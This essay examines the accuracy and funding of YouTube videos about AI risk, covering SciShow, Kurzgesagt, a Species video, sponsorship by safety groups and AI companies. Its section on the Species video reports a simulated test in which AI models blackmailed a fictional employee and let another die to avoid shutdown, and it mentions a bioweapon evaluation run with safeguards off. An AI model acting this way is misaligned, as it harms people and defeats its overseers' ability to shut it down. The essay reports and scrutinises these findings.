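The transcription is rough, with "Nobel Peace Prize winners" where the published essay has "Nobel Prize winners". It covers only this passage, so Green may use the word elsewhere in the episode, but the criticism appears to hold for the passage itself.

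The omission changes what the signatories seem to have endorsed. Without "extinction", the sentence could be about fraud, job losses or any other AI risk. But leaving out the statement's most frightening word is odd evidence of fearmongering. The blogger wonders whether Green wanted to spare viewers anxiety, to get them to ControlAI's website before they asked too many questions, or to avoid embarrassment. There is no evidence for any of these motives. By the blogger's count, ControlAI's page uses "extinction" three times, including in its first sentence, so viewers who followed the link would have seen it almost immediately.

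The blogger also wrongly claims that the Statement is not the document that multiple Nobel laureates signed. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis both signed it in 2023 and won Nobel Prizes in 2024, Hinton in physics and Hassabis in chemistry. Green therefore described the signatories accurately on this point.

The blogger prefers the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which he calls "the actual statement". Its signatories warn of engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations, and never mention extinction. The Global Call appeared in September 2025, more than two years after the Statement, so the Statement can't be a cut-down version of it.

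Brown makes the argument more carefully. In the sources for *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, he treats the two documents as separate and faults SciShow for leaving out the Red Lines call. He names Hinton as a laureate who signed both and lists eleven others who signed only the Red Lines call. He overlooks Hassabis. Three of the eleven, Ahmet Üzümcü, Jean Jouzel and Riccardo Valentini, were members of organisations that won the Peace Prize, not individual winners. Even with these corrections, more laureates signed the Red Lines call than the Statement.

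The omission alone doesn't prove bias, since a presenter need not cite every open letter. But if Green wanted to talk about AI risk in general, the Red Lines call would have suited him better, because its signatories endorsed a broad warning and he would not have needed to drop a word.

### Atomic power and the company tests

Green also compares the development of AI with that of atomic power. Brown calls the comparison factually incorrect, and the sources he lists suggest that his objection is about how quickly each developed. Niels Bohr announced the discovery of nuclear fission in January 1939, and the United States bombed Hiroshima six and a half years later, in August 1945. Researchers described the first artificial neural network in 1943, almost 80 years before ChatGPT.

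But the answer depends on the starting date. Fission was a specific breakthrough that made a bomb conceivable. The closest equivalent for ChatGPT may be the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, only five years before ChatGPT. Reasonable people could choose either date, so the comparison is too loose to prove much about AI, and Brown's dates don't make it a lie.

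Brown has a stronger case about a test at Anthropic. Green described an evaluation of whether the company's Claude model could help someone make a biological weapon. Brown cites Anthropic's documentation to show that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards. A viewer who doesn't know this could easily conclude that the public version of Claude would give the same help.

Developers have good reason to test a model this way, because they want to know what it can do if an attacker gets around its safeguards, and they learn very little about that from a model that refuses every question. The result is still relevant to AI risk, but more to misuse than to loss of control. The model in such a test does what the tester asks, so the result is weak evidence for the title "We've Lost Control of AI".

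Green also mentioned OpenAI's claim of a medal-level result at the International Math Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Brown cites an article about the organisers rebuking OpenAI over that claim. A rebuke may justify describing the result more cautiously, but it doesn't show that the model failed to solve the problems.

The two men also disagree about whether anyone understands AI. Green says in the transcribed passage that code can mimic a person's agency "without us really knowing how", and he quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, making a similar point in an essay. Brown made a separate video to refute that essay.

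Much of this dispute comes from two meanings of "understand". Engineers know how a language model is built and trained, and they can write down every calculation it performs. They generally can't explain why billions of those calculations produced one answer rather than another. Cynthia Rudin and Joanna Radin, whom Kurzgesagt cites for a similar claim, write that even a model's designers cannot understand how it combines its variables. Green's claim is right in this sense, but it isn't enough to support his title, because people can control many things they don't fully understand, including most medicines when doctors first prescribed them.

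### ControlAI's role and Green's reply

Both critics suspect that the episode served the AI industry. After ControlAI approached Brown about working together, he looked into the group and disliked what he found. In a passage that fromjason.xyz quotes, he says the group feels to him like "a propaganda arm of the AI industry".

The blogger suggests a possible mechanism. ControlAI lobbies Congress for a licensing system, which could shut down the freely available models that compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a reasonable objection to the policy, but a company can benefit from a policy it didn't ask for. The blogger admits that he can't tell where ControlAI's money comes from. Political groups backed by OpenAI and Meta have been attacking AI safety groups as "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. They say that the regulation the safety groups want would favour Anthropic.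 The blogger's theory could still hold for Anthropic alone, but he would need evidence of an arrangement.

His complaint about the form of the sponsorship is better. When a technology reviewer discusses an iPad and then advertises a phone case, viewers can easily separate the review from the advertisement. Brilliant's segment at the end of the Kurzgesagt video works the same way. But the SciShow episode is about the sponsor's cause, and Green ends by sending viewers to the sponsor. The blogger concludes that "the video itself is the advertisement". That fairly describes how the episode worked for ControlAI, although it doesn't show whether the group wrote or approved any of the script.

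In his statement to The Washington Post, as reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, Green addressed balance but not these particular criticisms. He wrote that he takes "all of these points of view seriously" and finds the technology "very weird". The unsponsored interviews he offered as evidence of variety appeared on his personal channel, so someone who watches only SciShow would have missed them. They are good evidence against the charge that Green promotes a single view, but they do little to defend the episode.

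One of those interviews was with Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The blogger accuses Green of "gushing" over him, but also reports that Green kept asking questions that Soares did not seem to like or have answers for. By that account, Green's manner was friendlier than the questions. The blogger also spends much of the essay on associations, such as a selfie that Soares's co-author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, took with Sam Altman, which is very weak evidence that the two share a political plan.

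### "Blackmail" becomes "murder"

Drew Spartz's channel Species released its most successful known video under two titles. The document *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown* seems to preserve the earlier one. The later title, "It Begins: An AI Literally Attempted Murder To Avoid Shutdown", appears in the list of the channel's videos in socialdiscovery.app's *Species*, where the entry is dated 1 October 2025.

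The video is based on a test in which Anthropic's researchers put AI models in simulated companies where an employee planned to shut them down, and recorded whether the models would harm him to prevent it. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* notes that the people were fictional and that nobody was harmed.

The video's narration can be heard in Asmongold TV's *AI just tried to kill someone to avoid shutdown*, in which a streamer plays the video and comments on it. In one scenario the narration describes, the models find emails showing that an employee will shut them down at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Models from Anthropic and Google blackmailed him over 95% of the time, and several others did so about 80% of the time. In another scenario, an employee is trapped in a server room as the heat rises and the oxygen runs low, and the model can cancel the alert that would bring help. Claude Opus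 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 let him die in more than half the runs, and some other models did so in over 90%. Spartz's source list cites Anthropic's appendix for these figures but gives page numbers only for the 95%.

One could defend the title by arguing that an attempt depends on what the attacker believes. Someone who fires into an empty bed, thinking a person is asleep in it, has arguably attempted murder. The models' written reasoning described the likely death, and they cancelled the alert anyway. In a version of the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. One would expect the opposite if the models had only been playing along with an obvious fiction.

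This defence assumes that a language model has beliefs and intentions of the kind that murder requires, which researchers dispute. More importantly, most people who see the title on YouTube will think that someone was in danger, and the word "literally" makes them less likely to look for another reading. Read that way, the title is false. Even on the generous reading it is misleading, because it leaves out the simulation, on which that reading depends. "AI models let a simulated employee die to avoid shutdown" would have been accurate and still alarming.

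Spartz's listed source for the murder claim is a Newsweek article whose headline says that AI *would* kill humans to avoid a shutdown. Spartz turned this claim about what AI might do into a report of something it had done. The original title was also inaccurate, because the target of the blackmail was a fictional company employee, not a researcher.

Viewers who keep watching learn that the researchers "set up a scenario". But the narrator also calls it a "sting operation", which usually implies real people, and describes the trapped man as if the accident had happened. The streamer, Asmongold, remarked early on that this was "actually happening now". He is only one viewer, and he reacts to things for a living, so his response shows only that it's possible to mistake the scenario for a real event.

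The narration also has smaller problems. The narrator says that the researchers "didn't even hint" at blackmail. They gave no instruction to blackmail anyone, but they put emails about the shutdown plan and the affair in the same inbox. He says that Claude behaved better when it "believed" it was in a test, but the researchers wrote only that it *stated* this. He also says that the "godfathers of AI" endorsed the results. Spartz's list has no source for that line, and its only entries for Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are talks that it dates to 2024, before the experiment.

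To Spartz's credit, the narrator reports that instructing one model not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, a finding that makes the models look more controllable. He calls 37% "disturbingly high", which is reasonable, given that the model was told not to do it.

Anthropic's researchers also wrote in 2025 that they had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments, which viewers needed to know to judge how urgent the danger was. That statement is now dated because of the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, though a break-in is far less extreme than killing someone to avoid a shutdown.

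Spartz credits the new title with the video's 10 million views. He may well be right, but nobody tested the two titles side by side, and YouTube's recommendations can revive an old video for other reasons. The case does show that a creator had an incentive to choose the less accurate title and described the choice to other creators as a success.

### Why these videos can't stand for the rest

Brown picked the Kurzgesagt and SciShow videos because he thought they were propaganda. The Species video became known because Spartz told the story of its title at an event for creators. Videos chosen for such reasons are likely to have more faults than most, so they can't show how often videos about AI risk mislead people.

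The choice of videos is also one-sided, because all three present AI as dangerous. A fair comparison would include videos that play down the danger, such as Brown's own, and check them just as closely. His list of Nobel laureates suggests that doing so would reveal errors there too.

A better study would draw videos at random from a list of channels and check the main claims in each against their sources. If 20 videos in a random sample of 100 contradicted their own sources on a main point, the true share would probably be between 13% and 29%. The researchers would need to decide in advance what counts as a main point, and they would have trouble checking channels that publish no sources. Kurzgesagt and Spartz made their mistakes easier to find by publishing their sources, and a study that checked only channels like these would make them look worse than less open ones.

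Even a perfect check against sources would not show why an error was made. Kurzgesagt's draft shows that someone toned down the script, but not who asked for the change. To find out whether ControlAI shaped the SciShow episode, a checker would need the contract or the drafts with the sponsor's comments.

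## Money from AI safety groups to video makers

AI safety groups fund videos about AI risk by sponsoring single videos, giving grants to channels and housing creators for weeks at a time. The sums range from a proposed $100 for a short clip to over $4 million for an animation channel. Funders have made some of their terms public, and ControlAI's role in one script is documented.

### A script that the sponsor helped write

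ControlAI says it collaborated on 14 videos published in 2025, with creators who together have more than 20 million subscribers. Some of these collaborations may have been unpaid. The Philadelphia Inquirer gives view counts for two of the paid videos but not the amounts paid. ControlAI's American arm is a 501(c)(4), a kind of nonprofit that can lobby freely and doesn't have to name its donors publicly. ControlAI lists both viral videos and draft bills for Britain and the United States as part of its work.

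The best-documented case is a 2025 video by Rational Animations, an animation channel that often covers AI. The narrator projects progress from early language models to "incomprehensible machine gods", calls this the default path, and says it would probably end in human extinction. Arthur Frost, one of the channel's writers, wrote the script with Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder. They adapted the key points of The Compendium, an online text about AI, and ControlAI gave several rounds of extensive feedback.

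When Rational Animations published the script, it credited Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, for helping write it. In the video, the narrator says that "our friends at ControlAI" made the explainer possible and tells viewers to visit ControlAI's website to join its movement, but viewers don't learn that Miotti helped write the script.

The script also overstates what experts believe. The narrator cites the Statement on AI Risk and then asks why so many scientists, chief executives and world leaders "expect this", meaning AIs that could kill everyone on earth. The signatories had agreed only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Elsewhere the narrator admits that the timing is uncertain and that the future could go other ways. Nobody outside the project knows who wrote the line, so it doesn't prove that ControlAI made the script worse, but it stayed in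 through several rounds of feedback from a specialist group.

*Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Michaël Trazzi, 2025) lists the video as having 1.4 million views by September 2025, so it may be the paid collaboration that The Philadelphia Inquirer later reported had 1.6 million.

### Talking points and payment by views

In *The first AI Safety Creator Affiliate Program*, Singh (2025) asked donors for up to $55,000 to pay about 100 creators for short videos. Akshyae Singh runs Explainable, a communications group that named the Center for AI Safety, ControlAI and Apart Research as partners whose topics it would distribute. He wanted creators with 10,000 to 100,000 followers because he believed audiences trust them more than they trust celebrities.

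Singh's staff would turn research papers into briefs with talking points, visuals and "narrative hooks", and would review each video before publication. Creators could present the material in their own way. The review would give the payer some editorial control, though its purpose was to catch mistakes. A good reviewer might have objected to the word "murder" in the title of Drew Spartz's Species video. The payer's control would depend largely on whether a creator could reject a change and still get paid, which the proposal doesn't specify. It also has no rule on disclosure.

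The pay would depend on a video's views after seven days, with $100 for 5,000 to 50,000 views, $200 for up to 100,000 and $400 above that. Singh put the cost of the lowest tier at about $2 to $4 per thousand views, but a video with 5,000 views would cost $20 per thousand. Creators would earn four times as much in the top tier as in the lowest but nothing extra for accuracy, so the review before publication would have to counter that incentive.

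Donors had pledged nothing with six days left, so the expansion may never have happened. Singh wrote that ten creators had already posted more than 15 videos and that his team had refined its briefs and reviews with them.

Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist who runs a YouTube science channel, said on 5 September 2026 that a sponsor had wanted her to use its own sentences and references in a video. The channel House of El has given a similar account. Such a request goes further than supplying talking points, because a video maker who relies on the sponsor's references may never see opposing evidence. Both accounts come from the people who received the offers. The offers themselves would show who sent them and whether the wording was a condition of payment or a suggestion. Without them, it would be unfair to blame a particular group based on either account.

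### Grants for willing creators

The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, makes grants through a programme it launched in 2025. By April 2026 it had funded 30 projects, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. On the application form, the institute said it planned to spend $100,000 a month.

Through its *Digital Media Accelerator*, the Future of Life Institute prefers to support creators who already have a following and want to raise awareness of AI risk, especially those who will keep returning to the subject. It suggests explainer series, daily AI news on TikTok and newsletters about safety research. Recipients must disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform". This is better than no rule, but a creator could reasonably read it as allowing either a spoken announcement or a line in the description that few viewers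 open.

The published terms don't mention script approval, but the institute does steer the choice of subject. Since September 2026 it has given priority to videos about the AI industry's "race-to-replace", harms and incidents involving advanced AI, and how people might lose control of it. The institute also says on the page that companies are "recklessly racing" and that top AI experts agree that extinction risk should be a global priority. Many do, but others, including Yann LeCun, did not sign the Statement, so a creator who copies the sentence would wrongly suggest that experts all agree.

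### Fellowships

The Frame Fellowship pays creators' costs and puts them in contact with AI safety researchers. Its notice for applicants, *The Frame Fellowship* (2025), offers flights, housing, meals, a stipend and help with production. According to a fellow's appeal for funds on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, the organisers are Manifund itself, the event space Mox and Singh's Explainable, and the partners include ControlAI. The first programme had a 60% quota for work on AI's effects on society but did not require a particular opinion, so a series about office automation could satisfy it.

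Money available after the fellowship may have influenced the fellows more than the quota did. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* (Singh, 2026) reports that 11 fellows, chosen from over 150 applicants, produced more than 260 pieces of content with an estimated 7 million views. It also reports that 60% of the fellows later received funding, contracts or partnerships from the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and other groups. A fellow who hopes for such support has a reason to please these groups, even if they set no conditions.

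The second programme, which began in September 2026, links some fellows to particular groups. Singh offered AI safety organisations a track in which Frame would "embed promising fellows to amplify your messages". Frame Fellowship's *Meet the Fellows* lists 14 people. One will turn the Center for AI Safety's research into popular content, and another will make videos with the Midas Project, which campaigns for AI companies to be accountable. Their work will resemble public relations more than independent reporting, and viewers would need to know about the placement. Others have their own plans, including a former BBC and CNN producer who wants to investigate present harms such as fraud.

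A looser programme ran in Berkeley in July 2026, partly funded by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky that has long warned of extinction from AI. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports that nearly 60 creators lived there rent-free on condition that they posted a short video every day. The organisers insisted that the videos did not have to be about AI. One organiser hoped the programme would bring more views per dollar than advertising, and valued the connections with creators who might become famous: "If we ever need to call on them, then we can." Transformer is also connected to the AI safety movement, since its publisher runs a fellowship that trains and funds journalists to cover AI.

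### Open Philanthropy, Kurzgesagt and Rational Animations

A few wealthy donors fund several of these efforts. The largest is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the philanthropy of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invites applications for informative, evidence-based YouTube videos, documentaries and podcasts.

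Its grants to Rational Animations come to $2.785 million, according to Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*. The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed, gave another $400,000. Rational Animations then told them that its grants totalled $4,395,132. On these figures, Open Philanthropy supplied at least 63% of the total:

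2,785,000 ÷ 4,395,132 = 0.63.

A channel that depends this heavily on one donor may hesitate to offend it, whatever the terms of the grant. The same would be true of a channel with one large advertiser.

Kurzgesagt has a wider range of supporters. Its page for prospective sponsors, *Let's create together!*, lists Open Philanthropy, the Gates Foundation, the European Union and the Red Cross among its partners but gives no amounts. A sponsor can buy an advertisement at the end of a video, as Brilliant did for the video on superintelligence, or cover the production costs of a whole video and receive a credit. Kurzgesagt presents the second option as a way to "raise awareness for a certain topic" and says it loves to work with "like-minded people" who share its interests.

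A sponsor can therefore bring a subject to Kurzgesagt. The channel doesn't specify in its terms whether a sponsor may also comment on drafts or choose experts. It says Open Philanthropy had no influence on the superintelligence video. If that is true, Open Philanthropy did neither for that video. Kurzgesagt also says that experts check every video and that each one has a source list. These safeguards helped expose the mistakes in the superintelligence video, but they can't show which subjects the channel would have covered without sponsors.

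### The price of a viewer's attention

Abramovitch and Chen wanted to help donors compare channels, as the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health. They proposed this formula:

quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three factors give the number of minutes people spent watching. Qa is the quality of the audience. It is 1 for people drawn at random from the world's population and higher for those with more influence or resources, up to perhaps a billion if the only viewer is the American president. Qf, for fidelity, covers how well the video gets its message across and how important the message is. The average video by Robert Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube, is set to 1. Qm is how well the message matches the donor's values, from 1 for the message the donor most wants to spread to −1 for its exact opposite. Dividing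 the result by the cost gives a score per dollar.

Miles's own channel makes a convenient example. Abramovitch multiplied each video's views by its length and assumed that people watched about a third of it, which came to 31.6 million minutes. He put the cost at $1 million over ten years, based on grants of about $300,000 over three years. Miles's audience got a Qa of 12, and his Qf is 1 by definition. If a donor fully agrees with his message, so that Qm is also 1, the score is

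31,600,000 × 12 × 1 × 1 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 379 per dollar.

Without the audience factor, Miles's figure would be about 32. Abramovitch set Miles's factor at 12 largely because nearly everyone he asked about AI safety YouTubers named Miles first, and three people told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. A channel therefore scores higher for recruiting people to the field as well as for informing them.

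The next table changes only the message of Miles's channel. Abramovitch and Chen use these three messages to explain Qm, with these values for a donor who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety.

| Message | Qm | Score per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Take up a career in AI safety | 1 | 379 |
| Pause AI | 0.5 | 190 |
| Accelerate AI as fast as possible | −1 | −379 |

In the last row, a larger audience or a clearer explanation makes the score worse, so a good teacher with the wrong message counts as harmful. The formula also has no factor for accuracy. Unless its errors made it less clear or less popular, a misleading video with the donor's preferred message would score higher than an accurate one with a message the donor likes half as much.

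One would expect this from a donor who wants to change minds. A health charity would also refuse to fund an anti-vaccination video, however well made. But vaccines have been tested on large numbers of people, while specialists disagree about extinction risk from AI, so a donor who gives Qm a large role is paying to spread one side of an open question.

There is no evidence that the Future of Life Institute or Coefficient Giving uses this formula. Abramovitch called Qm the most subjective of the factors, invited readers to enter their own values and said that the ranking shouldn't cause large shifts in funding. But the idea behind the formula did reach one funder, the Frame Fellowship, which Chen helped Singh to found. Mox, one of Frame's organisers, promoted a similar fellowship for 20 creators as "attention arbitrage", with about 120 viewer minutes per dollar.

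The scores are also unstable. Trazzi, whose clips did badly in the ranking, replied that Abramovitch had underestimated their viewing time by a factor of ten and overstated their cost. With his corrections, their score rose from 18 to 389 per dollar. Abramovitch said he was happy to correct data but defended his cost estimate because it included unpaid work. Trazzi had an interest in the outcome, but scores that can change twentyfold when one creator disputes the inputs are a poor basis for choosing between channels.

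Trazzi also thought minutes were the wrong measure if donors wanted people to act. His example was "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", a video from the small channel Siliconversations that urged viewers to email their representatives with ControlAI's tool. It led to over 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or about one for every 40 views. At that rate, the Rational Animations video would have produced 35,000 emails. Trazzi understood from both organisations that it had produced far fewer than the Siliconversations video.

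The number of emails can overstate how many people acted. ControlAI reports over 160,000 messages to lawmakers from just over 30,000 people, or about five each. If that ratio held for the Siliconversations video, around 400 people sent the 2,000 emails, which is 0.5% of the views.

Others who sought money for such work were just as open about wanting to alarm viewers. In Manifund's *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators*, the French group CeSIA proposed to advise video makers on AI risk and test which framings worked best. It wrote that "raising concerns is clearly the objective", but warned that fear can leave people defensive or paralysed unless they also hear what they can do.

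### Influence or selection

Sponsors may change what video makers say, as critics often assume, or they may choose makers who already agree with them. A maker's videos should shift after the money arrives if payment changes the maker's views, but should stay much the same if sponsors are choosing makers who already agree.

There is plenty of evidence of selection. The Future of Life Institute looks for creators who are interested in AI safety, and Frame considered applicants' "past AI safety engagement" for its second programme. Creators can also select sponsors, and Kurzgesagt prefers like-minded ones. At the end of the ControlAI video, the Rational Animations narrator says the subject "has always been important to us", and the channel's earlier videos on AI support this. Spartz was already making videos about AI takeover when he spoke to the Frame fellows.

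Some cases suggest influence, most clearly Miotti's work on the Rational Animations script, because the payer contributed to the text. Frame's quota must have affected fellows who had mostly covered other subjects, such as romance novels. Hank Green doubts that AI would kill everyone, so it is hard to explain the SciShow episode by saying he already agreed with ControlAI. Avalon Warren, who mostly posted about hair, makeup and fashion, made a video about the Hugging Face break-in during the July programme in Berkeley. But she may have become sincerely interested, and many other people were talking about the break-in that month.

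That programme set no quota, and one of its founders, Ronny Fernandez, said he would encourage videos against taking extinction risk seriously. Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the fellows' videos and saw none that argued this. Selection could explain the absence, since the application form asked for people's "take on AI", and so could social pressure. Fernandez worried that fellows would have an incentive to agree with organisers they thought were cool. Not all the videos were hostile to AI. One fellow's most successful video, with over 6 million views, debunked misinformation about how much water data centres use.

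Funding changes what audiences see even if it goes only to presenters who are already concerned about AI risk. Suppose 50 of 1,000 science channels already worry about extinction, and each makes one video a year about it. If a funder pays 20 of them to make five more each, the number of such videos rises from 50 to 150 without anyone changing their mind. A viewer may think that concern among science presenters has tripled. Disclosure helps only if viewers realise that payment can affect how many videos exist as well as what is in them.

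Frame could easily test the two explanations. It turned away most of its applicants, so an independent researcher could compare the fellows' videos, before and after the programme, with those of applicants who narrowly missed a place. If only the fellows' videos changed, that would point to influence. This would be better than inferring motives from a sponsor's name, but with 11 fellows in the first group and 14 in the second, it would detect only large effects.

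### Whether extinction warnings help AI companies

Another criticism is that these videos serve the AI industry. Critics argue that warnings about extinction lead to licences, audits and other rules that large companies can afford to comply with but start-ups and developers of freely available models can't. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Jason, the blogger at fromjason.xyz who criticised Green, calls this an "obvious" strategy to kill open source and leave AI to a few billionaires.

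Elon Musk and Vice President JD Vance made versions of this argument in September 2026. 聯合新聞網's *AI可能殺光所有人類、美中競賽不能停？*, a Taiwanese article based on reporting by The Guardian, says that Musk described the campaign as a long-prepared psychological operation. Vance found it a little odd that so many AI companies were begging for regulation, and compared it to a Trojan horse. Musk's position is unclear, because he also said he agreed with Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*.

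Moskovitz's philanthropy has paid Kurzgesagt and Rational Animations. He and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, are among the AI safety movement's most influential donors, and both invested early in Anthropic. Ji (2026) writes in *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* that ControlAI's only publicly named funder led Anthropic's Series A, an early investment round. That description fits Tallinn. Ji, whose blog is openly hostile to ControlAI, has had to withdraw a claim that the group drafted the American bill to ban superintelligence. Relying on TIME, Ji now writes that ControlAI wrote the British bill and consulted on the American one.

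These ties give the donors a possible financial motive, and viewers would reasonably want to know about them, but they don't show that the donors paid for videos to help Anthropic. Both men could have invested in a company that promised to be careful and funded warnings about AI out of the same concern. Coefficient Giving declined to comment for the Washington Post article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, and Tallinn did not respond.

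The rules also might not help the company. Yoshua Bengio doubts that there is an elaborate lobbying plan, because slowing down is against the interests of AI companies that are preparing to sell shares at valuations of perhaps trillions of dollars. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company has 25% of a $100 billion market, or $25 billion in sales. If a new law drives out smaller rivals and raises the company's share to 35%, but also shrinks the market to $60 billion, its sales fall to $21 billion. The company gains only if the market stays above about $71 billion (25 ÷ 0.35).

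Bengio's reply is therefore a good answer to the idea that companies want a general slowdown for profit. It is a weaker one to the idea that they want rules that burden rivals and leave the leaders alone. Some of Amodei's proposals would do this. He wants tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Both would hurt Chinese developers, some of whom give away models that compete with Anthropic's. A former Hugging Face engineer, cited in the Taiwanese article, thinks this is Amodei's real purpose. Amodei says the United States must keep its lead during a slowdown, and the proposals are consistent with either explanation.

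ControlAI's main demand, a ban on superintelligence, is harder to see as a favour to Anthropic, because it would stop the leading companies from building what they are racing to build. Ji responds that the American bill's summary covers any system that someone can "easily" modify to gain the banned abilities. Developers who publish their models for anyone to modify could therefore face prosecution, while Anthropic and OpenAI could go on selling access to models kept on their own computers. A ban could protect today's leaders from competition, but they would give up the product that investors are paying for.

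Another reply, from the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, is that AI companies, Anthropic especially, discourage their staff from talking about extinction, which would be strange if the warnings were marketing. He cites interviews by Palisade Research in which the people who spoke about extinction tended to be former employees. This counts against a coordinated publicity campaign, although a company may silence junior staff because it wants its chief executive to speak for it. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, has publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at over 10%.

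The industry's own behaviour is better evidence. If extinction warnings helped AI companies in general, the political groups backed by Meta and OpenAI would be hurting their backers by attacking "doomers". That leaves the narrower claim about Anthropic, for which the critics have shown shared donors and some convenient policies, but not an agreement.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who advised Kurzgesagt, denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he told The Washington Post that many advocates are at risk of being "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose solutions that would hurt them. This is easier to check than a secret plan, because if he is right, videos funded by safety groups should criticize Anthropic less than its competitors or avoid remedies that would cost it money. The Rational Animations script calls for stopping or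 slowing development and exempts no company. One script is not enough to settle the question, but a content analysis of funded and unfunded videos could.

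## Money from AI companies and their political groups to video makers

AI companies and their investors pay video makers too, mostly to advertise products but also to spread political messages. The clearest case of such payment on an educational channel is from 2021 and involved driverless cars. The political campaigns of 2026 used lifestyle creators and partisan accounts, often without telling viewers who was paying.

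### Waymo and Veritasium

In July 2021 Derek Muller, the creator of Veritasium, took his first ride in a driverless car. Waymo owned the car and paid for the video of the ride. Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, also owns Google and YouTube. Veritasium has 18 million subscribers, according to Scientific American's *YouTube Science Star Derek Muller Confronts PFAS “Forever Chemicals”*.

In Veritasium's *Why You Should Want Driverless Cars On Roads Now* (2021), Muller argues that driverless cars are already safer than human drivers. He says that Waymo's cars have driven over 20 million miles, far more than any person has, and that human error causes 94% of crashes. He also expects driverless cars to reduce congestion and help people with disabilities.

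The two numbers prove less than they seem to. Even if people cause 94% of crashes, a computer wouldn't necessarily prevent that many, because it would fail to avoid some and cause others of its own. As for the mileage, about 1.3 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States at the time. Over Waymo's distance, ordinary drivers would have had

20 million × (1.3 ÷ 100 million) = 0.26 deaths.

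A car as dangerous as a human driver would therefore have had about a 77% chance of covering 20 million miles without a death. Minor crashes are common enough to compare over that distance, but the mileage alone couldn't show that Waymo's cars would save lives.

The video's description on Veritasium's website says, "Waymo sponsored this video and provided access to their technology and personnel." It refers viewers to Waymo's safety reports, which are also listed first in its short list of references. Viewers could learn that Waymo had paid, but not whether it had approved the script. Fourmilab's blog post *The Case for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) noted that Waymo had made the same safety case in a report that February.

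In *Veritasium: A Story of YouTube Propaganda*, video essayist Tom Nicholas used the video as his main example of companies and billionaires paying educational channels to spread "little more than corporate propaganda". Nicholas also had a sponsor, the software company Surfshark, but its advertisement was a separate segment about an unrelated product.

Muller replied in the comments with five factual objections, and Nicholas answered each one. A thread on the forum Tildes, *Veritasium: A story of YouTube propaganda*, includes a copy of the exchange. One objection was about the crash of Asiana Flight 214, which Muller had presented as a human failure. He quoted the official finding that the crew had mismanaged the descent. Nicholas quoted the next sentence, which lists as contributing causes the complexity of the plane's automatic controls and Boeing's inadequate description of them. Both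 quotations are accurate, but Muller's video gave only the finding about the crew, which supported its argument.

The omission of Waymo's maps matters more. Its cars rely on detailed maps of the streets where they drive, and Nicholas says the video didn't mention them. When Nicholas described a junction with faded markings and an overgrown hedge, Muller replied that the cars' maps would show where the stop signs were. The video should have told viewers about the maps, because a car that depends on them can't simply start driving in a new city.

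Muller also asked why Nicholas had left out a study that recreated 72 fatal crashes in simulation and found that Waymo's software would have avoided or softened nearly all of them. Nicholas replied that Waymo's own staff had written it and that he could find no sign of peer review. This kind of study also leaves out crashes that only a computer would cause, because it starts from crashes that human drivers had.

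Muller didn't respond to the criticism of the 94% figure or to the first 20 minutes of Nicholas's video, which are largely about sponsorship. But some of the criticism was too harsh. One viewer in the thread pointed out that Muller's video does show some of the car's flaws, such as being overcautious and having to go round the block during a ride. The same viewer had understood from the label that the whole video was sponsored and hadn't expected critical reporting.

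Muller believes computers will make roads safer, and wrote, "No one has to pay me to tell you that." He may well have believed it before Waymo approached him, in which case Waymo selected a presenter who already agreed. That would explain his enthusiasm better than it explains why the video left out the maps. Nicholas showed that the video closely followed Waymo's case, but not whether Waymo asked for that.

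### Deals to promote AI products

CNBC reported in February 2026 that Microsoft and Google had paid some creators between $400,000 and $600,000 each for partnerships lasting several months. *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000* (Shibu, 2026) reports that such deals usually cover a series of posts and that sponsored creators tend to demonstrate the tools at work. Many AI brands also pay up to $100,000 per post for shorter campaigns.

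Plunkett (2026), in *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers*, attributes the range for Microsoft and Google to one unnamed person familiar with the deals. It shouldn't be taken as the usual price. Megan Lieu, a business influencer whose largest sponsorship has been with Anthropic, said her biggest contracts are normally around $30,000, a twentieth of the top figure.

Some creators refuse these deals. Jack Lepiarz, a Renaissance fair performer with more than 7 million followers, turned down $20,000 to promote AI image generators. He said he couldn't support something that would make it harder for "normal people to make a living". According to Mint, others told CNBC that they had ethical, environmental or creative objections, or feared a backlash from their audiences.

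If the creators who worry most about AI refuse money from AI companies and their political groups, the paid posts will come from creators who worry less. Funding from safety groups has the opposite effect, selecting for creators who worry more.

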